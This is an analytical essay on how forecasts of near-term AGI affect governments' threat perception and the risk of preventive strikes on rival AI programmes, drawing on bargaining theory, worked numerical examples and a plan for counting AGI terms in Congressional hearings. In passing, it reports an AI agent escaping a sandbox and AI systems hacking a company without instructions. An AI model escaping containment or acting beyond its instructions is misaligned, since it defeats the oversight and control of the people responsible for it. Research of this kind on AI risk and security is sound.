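# How claims that AGI is near affect governments' perception of threat

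## The claims, the people who hear them, and the question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the companies trying to build such systems, and the heads of all three have predicted that AGI will arrive within a few years. Some company leaders, former employees and policy analysts also argue that the first country to build AGI will gain a military and economic lead that its rivals cannot close, and that the race is between the United States and China.

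If these claims are right, they describe a danger to national security as well as a technology. An official who accepts them has reason to move quickly to fund data centres, guard laboratories against spies and keep advanced chips away from a rival. The official might also conclude that sabotage or force is needed to stop the rival's programme before it succeeds. Greater urgency and greater readiness to use force are separate effects, though writers on AI and security often treat them as one. The question is whether claims that AGI is near produce either effect in governments, and whether officials' doubts about hype weaken it. Both effects work through threat perception, an official's judgement of how able and willing another actor is to do harm, and how soon.

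### Short timelines, fast takeoff, decisive strategic advantage

The strong form of the claim combines three ideas. "Short timelines" means that AGI or superintelligence will arrive within a few years. "Fast takeoff" means that AI will go from about human level to far beyond it in a year or less. A "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals and keep them from catching up. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the online AI policy publication Transformer, these ideas became popular in US policy circles after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. They are logically separate. A person can expect AGI soon and still think that it will spread gradually through the economy without giving anyone a decisive advantage.

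Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, asserted all three at book length in *Situational Awareness*. He based his case for short timelines on trends. The computing power behind leading models roughly triples each year, and algorithms become more efficient at about the same rate, so together they have the effect of a tenfold increase in computing power every year. He added the gains from turning chatbots into agents that can carry out tasks. He estimated that this growth took OpenAI's models from the abilities of a preschooler to those of a smart high-school student in four years, and argued that one more jump of that size would make AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

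The argument for fast takeoff also assumes that hundreds of millions of copies of such a system could take over AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress, five orders of magnitude, into a year or less. Much of the security argument depends on this assumption because it makes a small lead more valuable. At the ordinary pace of half an order of magnitude a year, a laboratory that is six months ahead has algorithms not quite twice as efficient as its rival's. At five orders of magnitude a year, they would be about three hundred times as efficient. *The Free World Must Prevail* therefore suggests that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes the same mechanism in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* and adds that the leader could use its advantage to interfere with adversaries' AI development.

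Aschenbrenner used the Gulf War of 1991 to show what such a lead would mean in war. The American-led coalition, whose technological lead he put at 20 to 30 years, lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be worth as much. The comparison fairly illustrates what better weapons do once an army has them in the field, but it is not evidence that progress in software would turn into fielded weapons nearly that fast, which is the disputed part. He granted that unknown scientific limits and "many frictions" could slow things down, but judged that they would not slow them enough to matter.

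Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, partly agreed with this in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He avoided the term AGI and wrote of "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. But he rejected the idea that it would transform the world within days, because experiments, hardware and human institutions limit the speed of change. He advised a coalition of democracies to seek a clear lead, "even just a temporary one", by scaling up quickly and blocking or delaying adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would then combine military superiority with an offer to share the benefits. An official could find a strong argument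 for export controls in this, but the strategy he described does not include attacking anyone's laboratories.

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) turned the three ideas into a month-by-month story, *AI 2027*. In March 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. By September its systems make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. In December, in the version where the race continues, it has a superintelligence, "much better than the best human at every cognitive task". The story became widely known by its date, but Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they moved the forecast's median a year and a half later.

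### What company leaders said in 2026, and what AI could do

In January 2026 Amodei published a sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to Fortune (2026), the sequel's main points were that powerful AI might be one to two years away and that policymakers should consider that it may pose "the single most serious national security threat" in a century.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has spoken more loosely. In July he said that the singularity was already here, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The term means a hypothetical point at which AI advances so fast that it escapes human control and comprehension. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that, on a podcast released on 6 December, he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", which implies that it had not yet arrived.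 Sanders points out that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, which makes such claims hard to disprove. A few days before the podcast, Altman had described OpenAI's next class of models as the smartest thing known to humanity in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

Such talk invites the suspicion that the whole subject is salesmanship. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers a theory of how that would work, in which "deep hype" places its promises in a future so distant and vague that nobody can check them, and so attracts money and attention for much longer than an ordinary fad would. This description fits statements about the singularity, but it fits a forecast of AGI by 2027 rather badly, because readers can check a date. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach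 checked some of the forecasts in *Situational Awareness* and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. The US government, for instance, loosened export controls, whereas Aschenbrenner had expected it to tighten security.

The capabilities are real. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was doing 90 per cent of the programming behind Anthropic's products, including its own AI. In July, OpenAI's technology hacked another company on its own. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. The 2024 definition of powerful AI included proving unsolved mathematical theorems, which AI systems did repeatedly during 2026. Officials therefore have much more evidence for short timelines in December 2026 than they had in 2024. These results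 bear less directly on decisive strategic advantage, because a model's ability to find a proof or break into a network is little evidence that a country six months ahead could disarm a nuclear power.

The policy advice attached to the claims has also shifted. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, with proof of adequate safeguards at each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they left open where to set the first limit and who would check compliance. On the December podcast Altman said he was not very confident that "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human input) would go well for people. RSI is the usual mechanism behind predictions of a fast takeoff, so a belief that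 superintelligence is close can support a call for restraint as easily as a call to race. But the idea of a decisive advantage persists. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that he told employees in October about three paths the industry had discussed, including one in which a single company wins and "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI runs.

### Who hears the claims, and how

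The officials who matter for this question are legislators, White House staff, intelligence analysts and military planners. Legislators control budgets and hold hearings. White House staff, including those of the National Security Council, present choices to the president. Analysts judge what a rival can do and intends to do, and planners prepare military options long before anyone decides to use them.

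Testimony is the most visible way that claims about AI reach officials. Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. He argued that the country quickest to integrate new technology into war-fighting wins, which doesn't depend on AGI. Officials hear many such arguments about an AI race, and their effects are easy to mistake for effects of AGI claims. Company leaders also speak to officials and their advisers outside legislatures. Amodei took questions at the Council on Foreign Relations from an audience of about 150 people in the hall and 350 online, and Altman addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026.

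Essays reach more people than speeches. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, summarised *Situational Awareness* and mentioned that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article for military readers from Marine Corps University Press, predicts that AGI will emerge within a decade or sooner and argues that the military profession must advise policymakers on winning the race to it. According to Axios, Amodei wrote the January 2026 essay to jar people and believed that government was vastly underestimating what could go wrong.

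A claim on a company leader's website can pass almost directly into advice for a president. In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, addressed a memo on AGI to the incoming president. Its *Memos to the President* says that "the next level of AGI" is expected "this year", citing in a footnote a blog post by Altman and a magazine article by Ylli Bajraktari, the group's own head. Because the memo borrows a scale on which AGI comes in levels, it is unclear what would have had to happen in 2025 for the prediction to fail. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) says that definitions of AGI are "all over the map", from human-level ability to a new form of superintelligent life. Lindsay, a scholar of technology and security at Georgia Tech, puts the chance of AGI by 2027, or even 2041, at about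 zero, but he uses a demanding definition in which one system exceeds human cognition in all areas. Since September 2026 President Trump has also used "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general.

Ideas about AGI also reach governments less visibly, through advisory commissions and people changing jobs. Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which in 2021 called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, worked at the commission and later in the White House science office. The Horizon Fellowship placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Transformer, which traces these links, discloses that its own main funder, Open Philanthropy, also paid for the fellowship and for two of the research organisations it describes.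 Not everyone who moves from industry to government believes AGI is near. Sriram Krishnan, who came to the Trump White House from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has dismissed the idea. Across all these routes, many of the people making claims about AGI have something to sell or a regulation to avoid, which gives officials a reason to doubt them.

### From hearing a forecast to favouring a strike

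For a claim about AGI to end in an attack on a rival's programme, four things have to happen in order:

1. An official hears the claim.
2. The official believes it enough to feel urgency.
3. The official applies it to a rival state, and concludes that this state is trying to reach AGI and might succeed.
4. The official decides that preventive action is needed.

The process can stop at any step. According to a *New Yorker* report recounted in Transformer, Altman warned people in US intelligence in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public funding so that OpenAI could keep up. One official who heard the claim did not believe it, and later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Another official might believe that AGI is near but worry mainly about accidents or terrorists. A third might notice that the AI+ Initiative, China's most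 comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI, and decide that China is pursuing a different goal. Even an official who is sure that China is close behind can respond by building faster, tightening laboratory security, withholding chips or opening talks. Aschenbrenner, who was very alarmed about a Chinese lead, recommended more computing power and far better security.

Evidence that officials have reached one point in this sequence therefore does not show that they have reached the next. A legislator who says "AGI" in a hearing has at least heard of it. A larger budget suggests urgency, provided that AGI was the reason for it, and export controls aimed at China suggest that officials connect that urgency to a rival. Only plans, orders or statements about sabotage and force bear directly on the final decision. Suppose, for illustration, that half of those who heard the claim believed it,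 half of the believers applied it to a rival, and half of those favoured preventive action. Only one listener in eight would then favour preventive action, so a claim can be widely heard and still produce little support for force. However, a president and a handful of advisers decide on the use of force, so the average opinion of Congress may be a poor guide to what a government would do.

*AI 2027* imagines how US officials might respond to claims that AGI is near. In February 2027, an AI company briefs the government, and AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. By May, the president's advisers agree that AGI is probably imminent but disagree about its implications. In August, the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres as a last resort. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises to write the scenario, which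 is a considered guess about how governments would behave rather than an observation of their behaviour.

The last decision concerns preventive action, which means using sabotage, cyberattack or military force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. An example is bombing a laboratory because of what it may produce in two years. Preemptive action is the use of force against an attack that a state believes is about to happen, such as bombing an enemy's missiles as crews prepare to launch them. Export controls also aim at prevention but use none of these means, so they are better evidence of urgency than of readiness to use force.

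Claims about AGI, almost by their nature, give reasons for prevention, since training a model does not mean a country is about to attack anyone. Short timelines blur the line between prevention and preemption. If superintelligence would give a rival dominance within months, a strike on its data centres can be presented as a response to something imminent, even though the rival is about to gain a capability, not launch an attack. The texts' wording adds to the confusion. *The Free World Must Prevail* says that superintelligence could let its owner "preemptively take out" an adversary's nuclear deterrent, but does not suggest that the adversary is about to fire. The memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project asks for options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems "weaponized against the United States", although "weaponized" suggests a system already in hostile use and "delay" fits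 one that a rival is still building.

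## Theory: how a forecast could make a preventive strike look necessary

Bargaining theory offers the standard explanation of why a state might attack a rival that has not yet harmed it. The theory treats war as a failure to reach a deal. Because war destroys lives and property, two governments that could foresee how a war would end should both prefer to settle on roughly those terms without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon, found essentially two reasons why rational governments might still fight. They have private information about their own strength and resolve, and an incentive to lie about it. They may also be unable to promise credibly to keep a deal, even one that both sides prefer to war. This inability, called a commitment problem, is the usual explanation of preventive war.

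### The promise that a rising state cannot make

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains why a state that is strong today but expects to be weak later may attack a rising one. While it is strong, it can lock in a good settlement by force. To prevent this, the rising state must promise concessions worth at least as much as that settlement. But some of the concessions fall due later, when the rising state has grown strong and has little reason to keep making them. If the shift in power is large and rapid enough, the rising state is "certain to want to renege". The declining state foresees this and attacks while it is still strong.

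An example with invented numbers shows why both the size and the speed of a shift in power matter. States A and B share something worth 100 in this decade and another 100 in the next. A war now would settle who gets the whole 200. A has a 70 per cent chance of winning and would lose 10 in the fighting, so war is worth 130 to A. B has a 30 per cent chance and would lose the same amount, so war is worth 50 to B. A peaceful split of 135 to A and 65 to B would leave both better off. However, B can hand over at most 100 in this decade, so it would have to promise the other 35 for the next. Suppose that by then A's chance of winning a war has fallen to 10 per cent. A would lose as much in fighting over the remaining 100 as it could expect to gain, so it could no longer enforce the promise. Peace is then worth at most 100 to A, less than the 130 it expects from war, so A attacks now.

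If A's chance of winning fell only to 50 per cent, a war in the second decade would still be worth 40 to A, so B would have to concede about that much to avoid one. Peace would then be worth up to 140 to A, and A would have no reason to attack. B behaves the same way in both versions, and only A's forecast of B's future strength differs.

*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) notes that economic shifts this large and rapid are exceedingly rare. Ordinary growth usually leaves governments time to adjust. But the strong form of the AGI claim describes such a shift. A decisive strategic advantage would make it large and lasting, a fast takeoff would make it rapid, and short timelines would bring it close enough that waiting for better information looks dangerous. All three parts are needed. A government that expects AGI in 2028 but thinks it will take twenty years to change armies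 and economies is in something like the second version of the example, and can keep bargaining.

Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied this theory to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. They judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. According to a later version of the study, quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, war is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. The risk falls if AI spreads slowly, because a state that is behind can expect to catch up.

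Private information adds to the danger of war. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that both of Fearon's mechanisms apply to advanced AI, the commitment problem most of all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore disagree about who is ahead, and both could go to war expecting to win.

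It is less clear whether a faster race would make this better or worse. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND essay collection, includes opposing views. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long, murky period before AGI in which states misjudge each other, so a quick and open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it leads competitors to cut corners on safety and could convince a state that its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. If Kreps is right, a credible forecast that AGI is near could be reassuring, provided that each side can see what the other is doing. That is hard when the leading laboratories keep their best models to themselves.

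The bargaining argument is hard to refute from outcomes alone. A theorist can explain a strike by saying that the coming shift looked large, and the absence of one by saying that the expected losses looked too high. A fair test needs evidence of leaders' beliefs that is independent of their actions. The theory would be weakened if leaders privately expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AGI soon, had an effective way to stop it with few losses, saw no better alternative, and still did nothing. The theory would not explain an attack by a government that expected its own lead to grow.

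### How sure would a leader have to be?

The bargaining argument does not say how confident a leader must be in a forecast before acting on it. A simple inequality helps with this. A strike is worth its cost if

**p × d × s × L > C**

where:

- p is the leader's credence that the rival will reach AGI soon if nobody stops it;
- d is the credence that AGI, once the rival has it, will be decisive;
- s is the chance that a strike prevents this;
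- L is the loss to the leader's country if the rival succeeds;
- C is the expected cost of striking, including retaliation.

Suppose that L is 100, C is 20 and s is 0.4. A strike then looks worthwhile only if p × d exceeds 0.5. A believer who puts p at 0.8 and d at 0.9 gets 0.72 and strikes. A sceptic who halves both figures gets 0.18, which is too low to justify a strike. Moderate doubt about each part of the claim has a large effect because the two figures are multiplied.

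If the leader hears that defeat would mean permanent subjugation and raises L to 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.05 and the sceptic strikes as well, even though the sceptic's opinion of the technology has not changed. If instead the rival has nuclear weapons and C rises to 500, the threshold becomes 1.25. The product of two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so even someone certain of both parts of the claim holds back. The last row of the table shows the result if the leader then raises L again.

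| Loss L | Cost C | p × d must exceed | Believer (0.72) | Sceptic (0.18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.5 | strikes | holds back |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.05 | strikes | strikes |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1.25 | holds back | holds back |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.125 | strikes | strikes |

*In every row s is 0.4. All the numbers are invented.*

Doubt therefore restrains a leader only while the claimed stakes are bounded. An official who thinks AGI claims are probably hype, but accepts that the loser of the race would lose everything, has less reason for restraint than it first seems. Fear of retaliation can matter more than doubt, but it too has a limit if leaders can keep raising the claimed stakes. One reply is that a country could also lose everything in a nuclear war, in which case C should rise along with L.

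In an essay for Kreps and colleagues, thirty years after the bargaining article, Fearon used the term "AGI Calvinball" for the habit of crediting AGI with any power that physics allows. The name comes from a comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. He argued that if AGI would have such powers, the only rational course would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it would not make sense either, since nobody could safely trust their own government with godlike powers. He took this as a reason to reject the premise, and asked what AGI would struggle to do.

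Fearon's main answer was that a state with AGI would still struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time, using thousands of components that nobody can test together beforehand. The defender can add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide weapons near the attacker's cities. North Korea's economy is tiny beside America's, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion very dangerous. Fearon compared conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk.

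If this is right, nuclear weapons weaken the case for a preventive strike in two ways. A state that has them can still deter invasion after its rival gets AGI, which lowers d and L, and a rival that has them can retaliate against a strike, which raises C. Fearon concluded that the fear of China getting AGI first does not justify preemptive attacks or an intensive arms race. He thought a planned nuclear first strike was unlikely even if AGI made it more likely to succeed, and he worried more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. He acknowledged that his argument would fail if AGI provided some imagined powers, such as mass mind control, but he considered them fanciful.

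Rendall and colleagues are less sure, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, particularly if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Cuba is an imperfect precedent, since the missiles there were real weapons within range of American cities. It does show that leaders sometimes accept a risk of nuclear war even when they would not accept the war itself, and C should reflect this difference.

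Suppose that nuclear war would cost 5,000. A missile attack on data centres with a 10 per cent chance of starting one then has an expected cost of 500, the figure in the table's lower rows. A deniable cyberattack with a 0.4 per cent chance has an expected cost of 20. The threat of nuclear retaliation may therefore deter open strikes but do much less to deter covert sabotage. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, lists assassination, hacking and subtle sabotage as possible means, some of which he notes would cost the attacker very little. When an attack's expected cost is low enough, even a small chance of success can justify it. A cyber operation with a 5 per cent chance of success and an expected cost of 0.5 would appeal even to the sceptic with L at 100, because its expected benefit is 0.18 × 0.05 × 100, or 0.9.

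The inequality compares a strike only with doing nothing, although governments have other options. Suppose that tighter export controls would cost 5 and have a 0.2 chance of preventing the loss. For the believer with L at 100, a strike brings a net gain of 8.8 (28.8 minus 20), while the controls bring 9.4 (14.4 minus 5), so a believer who had to choose one would choose the controls. A government can therefore feel great urgency and still not want to use force. With L at 1,000, the strike is again the better option, with a net gain of 268 against 139 for the controls.

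The size of L in the inequality also depends on a judgement about the rival's intentions, because a powerful rival causes a large loss only if it uses its power to do harm. An official who expects AGI next year, and expects it to be decisive, would still have no reason to attack a trusted ally's laboratory. The RAND study that Clark quotes treats the judgement about intentions as a separate variable, the belief that conflict with the rival is inevitable.

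Governments can also discourage a strike without changing anyone's mind about AGI. Mueller's essay groups the options into protection, threats of punishment and reassurance. Protection, such as hardened or scattered data centres, lowers s. Threats of punishment raise C, although they work poorly against attacks that nobody can trace. Reassurance, such as openness or shared technology, lowers L by making the rival's success look less harmful. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favour a strategy of this kind that relies on making AI infrastructure more resilient. Even a leader convinced that AI will transform the world has good reason to hold back if a strike would probably fail or would invite ruin, so Clark's newsletter goes too far in claiming that conflict over AI probably depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled",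 meaning convinced in this way.

### Which side has the motive

In bargaining theory, the state with a motive to attack is one that is strong now and expects to decline. Before anyone has AGI, this is mainly the side that thinks it is behind, since a government that believes it is winning gains little by starting a fight. When American company leaders and analysts say that the first country to build AGI will dominate the rest, and that the United States is ahead, their claims should worry Beijing more than Washington. The case for mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposal to deter a bid for superintelligence by threatening sabotage, starts from this asymmetry. Its first premise, as IAPS reconstructs it, is that China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Claims that Americans make to win support at home may therefore raise the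 risk of an attack on American laboratories more than the risk of an attack by Americans.

This depends on whether Chinese leaders believe the claims. Mueller suggests that they might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, copy the result, and put it to use faster. That plan would make spying on American laboratories very useful and attacking them counterproductive. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI built by a private company. These are reasons for a low d in the inequality, and they don't depend on how soon AGI arrives, so Chinese leaders could be fully persuaded that AGI is near and still have no reason to strike.

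RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* concludes that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The inequality suggests some possible reasons. Once a government has AGI, it knows that AGI is possible and can see how useful it is. If AGI has also improved its weapons and defences, a strike on the runner-up is more likely to succeed and to bring smaller losses. The leader also becomes the state that expects to decline, because it expects to lose its monopoly.

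Something similar can happen before AGI exists if the leading country believes its lead is slipping. The strong American version of the claim is often that the United States is months ahead and that China could close the gap by stealing the models. This could alarm both governments, because it implies that Beijing may soon be powerless and that Washington's advantage may not last.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither did. In the single-round version, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each side has a motive to sabotage the other, so the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding decisive "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the possibility of preemptive strikes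 makes the rivalry less stable, while adding shared dangers such as misuse or loss of control can make cooperation possible. Repetition often helps cooperation in such games because a player who cheats can expect punishment in the next round. Belief in a decisive advantage weakens this deterrent, since the loser may be unable to punish anyone afterwards.

Root's result depends on the model's payoffs. If sabotage brought damaging retaliation, it would no longer be the best reply to everything the other side might do. The model can show which beliefs would make sabotage attractive, but it is not evidence that officials in either country hold them. Low-effort, deniable attacks on AI companies by both governments would fit the model well. Years of intense competition without sabotage, despite clear opportunities, would suggest that the real payoffs are different.

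### How officials come to believe the claim

The inequality takes a leader's probability estimates as given. Officials form these estimates from briefings, essays, demonstrations and one another's opinions, often with little time to check these sources. Research on misperception, securitisation and threat inflation offers different explanations of how the estimates might go wrong.

Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), argued that decision-makers tend to fit new information into their existing beliefs and to see other states as more hostile, unified and deliberate than those states really are. This suggests that an official who already thinks China seeks dominance will see a large Chinese data centre as part of a national AGI project, while a colleague who thinks AGI is hype will see it as an industrial subsidy. Officials in Washington can read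 a remark by the head of one Chinese laboratory as state policy, and officials in Beijing can read Altman's remarks the same way.

Misperception can also make officials too calm. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers, who have no experience of superintelligence, will probably dismiss it as science fiction. They think this lowers the risk of preventive war but also leads states to underestimate the danger of losing control of the AI. Jervis's account would be less plausible if officials with opposite views of China saw the same new evidence about AI and changed their estimates in the same direction by similar amounts. Disagreement among officials would not be enough to confirm it, because the evidence on AGI is ambiguous enough for careful people to disagree.

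Securitisation is the process of persuading an audience that an issue is a matter of survival and justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), treating the declaration of a threat as a speech act, an utterance that does something, as a promise does. The declaration succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) applies this to American warnings about Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware. The success of these warnings depends on whether European companies, officials and publics accept that ordinary business is a danger, and many of them have commercial reasons not to.

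Amodei's January 2026 warning of a once-in-a-century threat to national security, whether or not it was justified, was an attempt to persuade the government to act. A large spending programme would need the support of Congress, while a covert operation would need only a few people in the White House. Even if the warning persuaded officials, they would not necessarily choose a strike, since fear of losing control of AI could just as well lead them to a treaty with China.

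The theory's weak point is showing that officials accepted the claim that AGI is a matter of survival. Inferring this from the fact that they acted is circular. Better evidence would be officials repeating the claim in internal documents, or citing it when they set ordinary rules aside. Two findings would count against the theory as an explanation: governments taking exceptional measures before anyone had made the claim, or widely accepting it and changing nothing. Export controls under existing law and a larger research budget are weak evidence either way, since governments adopt such measures for many reasons.

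Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater or nearer than the evidence supports. In *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009), Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer measured it against what a disinterested analysis would justify. Much of this literature concerns the Iraq War of 2003, when the White House controlled the intelligence and the public could not check it. With AGI, the position is partly reversed, because companies hold most of the information and governments have to ask for it. Some of these companies also profit from alarm about China.

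In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations use a "purported" arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify putting AI into military systems under weaker safety standards than nuclear engineers accepted during the Cold War. If they are right, these claims add urgency and speed up the adoption of AI, but their argument does not show that the claims make anyone readier to attack China. Their view that AI's military usefulness is unsubstantiated is also weaker now that AI agents have broken into a real company without instructions to do so.

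It is hard to prove that claims about AGI are inflated, because there is no agreed estimate to compare them with. Forecasts that keep erring in the same direction, or that change with the speaker's interests rather than with the technology, would be stronger evidence than the speaker's financial interest, which does not make a forecast false. By this test, the charge of inflation is weaker against forecasts of AI progress, where many sceptics were wrong, than against claims about decisive advantage and China's intentions. Altman and Brockman's proposal to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the charge, that companies exaggerate AGI only so that they will be allowed to race.

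Officials' beliefs about AGI could matter even if every technical claim about it turned out to be wrong. Mitre (2025) made this argument to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee in March 2025, in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. The fifth problem is instability caused by the race to develop AGI. Mitre warned that perceptions of AGI's feasibility, and of the advantage from being first, could become as critical as the technology. States might then act "preemptively" against a capability that does not exist. Mueller agrees that for deterrence, the actual rate of progress matters less than what decision-makers believe about it.

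If Mitre and Mueller are right, policy will change when officials' beliefs change, even if the technology does not, and technical advances that officials fail to notice will have no effect. Evidence that governments ignore forecasts and react only to demonstrated abilities, such as successful hacking, would count against their argument. During 2026, forecasts and demonstrations became more alarming at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

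The testimony also shows why briefing officials about AGI is difficult. To prepare the Senate, Mitre had to describe a cyber weapon that could disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and a senator who remembered only that part would come away with a higher estimate of d. The same testimony said that adopting a technology well has historically mattered more than inventing it first, which suggests a lower d. Clark's newsletter calls this dilemma a trap, because informing leaders about powerful AI may make preventive attacks more likely, while keeping them ignorant leaves them unprepared. A briefing that covers the slow spread of military technology and the damage retaliation could cause, as well as the possible wonder weapons, would at least give officials information about every term of the inequality.

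In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of talking about an AI race from those of running one and of somebody winning it. They argued that talk alone can create fear and make it harder for countries to discuss safety together, even if no government is racing. It can also help start a real race, in which developers neglect safety and the risk of open or covert conflict grows. They recommended describing AI as a shared project with benefits for everyone.

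Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument implies that the language of a race affects policy independently of the rivalry itself. This is hard to establish, because politicians who distrust China are likely both to use that language and to favour harsh policies. The best evidence would come from cases in which the language changed while the rivalry stayed much the same. The rhetoric would matter less than Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared if a government stopped talking about a race but kept preparing sabotage, or talked about a race constantly while negotiating limits with China.

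## Measuring AGI language in Congress

Congressional hearings are a good place to look for changes in how officials talk about AI, because committees question witnesses in public and usually publish transcripts that name each speaker. Counting mentions of "AGI" in the transcripts over time would show whether the term had spread, but not whether the speakers thought AGI was near or feared that China would build it first. To learn that, a researcher has to read the passages and record what each speaker claimed.

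### How to count

Two large collections of congressional hearing transcripts already exist. *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains 32,435 transcripts of hearings held between January 1997 and January 2024. *C-QUERI* (Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar, 2025) splits 16,130 hearings available by April 2022 into more than three million turns of speech. Neither collection covers 2025 or 2026, so a study of AGI would have to add newer transcripts from GovInfo, the government's online archive. The study should include every committee or choose committees by a rule set in advance, because picking hearings already famous for their talk of AGI would guarantee a high count.

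Next, before seeing any results, the researcher commits to a list of terms: "AGI", "artificial general intelligence", "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) and "superintelligence". Near-synonyms such as Amodei's "powerful AI" need a separate count because they are also ordinary English. The two-word "super intelligence" needs one too, because President Trump now uses it for AI in general.

Because hearings vary in number and length, the useful figure is a rate:

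**uses per million words = uses ÷ total words × 1,000,000**

A June 2025 hearing of the House of Representatives' China committee ran to roughly 16,000 words and contained 23 uses of the listed terms, a rate of about 1,400 per million words. But the collection by Hiray and colleagues averages about 1,200 hearings a year, or 40 million words or more, so the same 23 uses would add only about half a use per million to the annual rate. Because a single hearing can have so little effect on an annual average, it helps to also report how many different members used the terms and in how many hearings.

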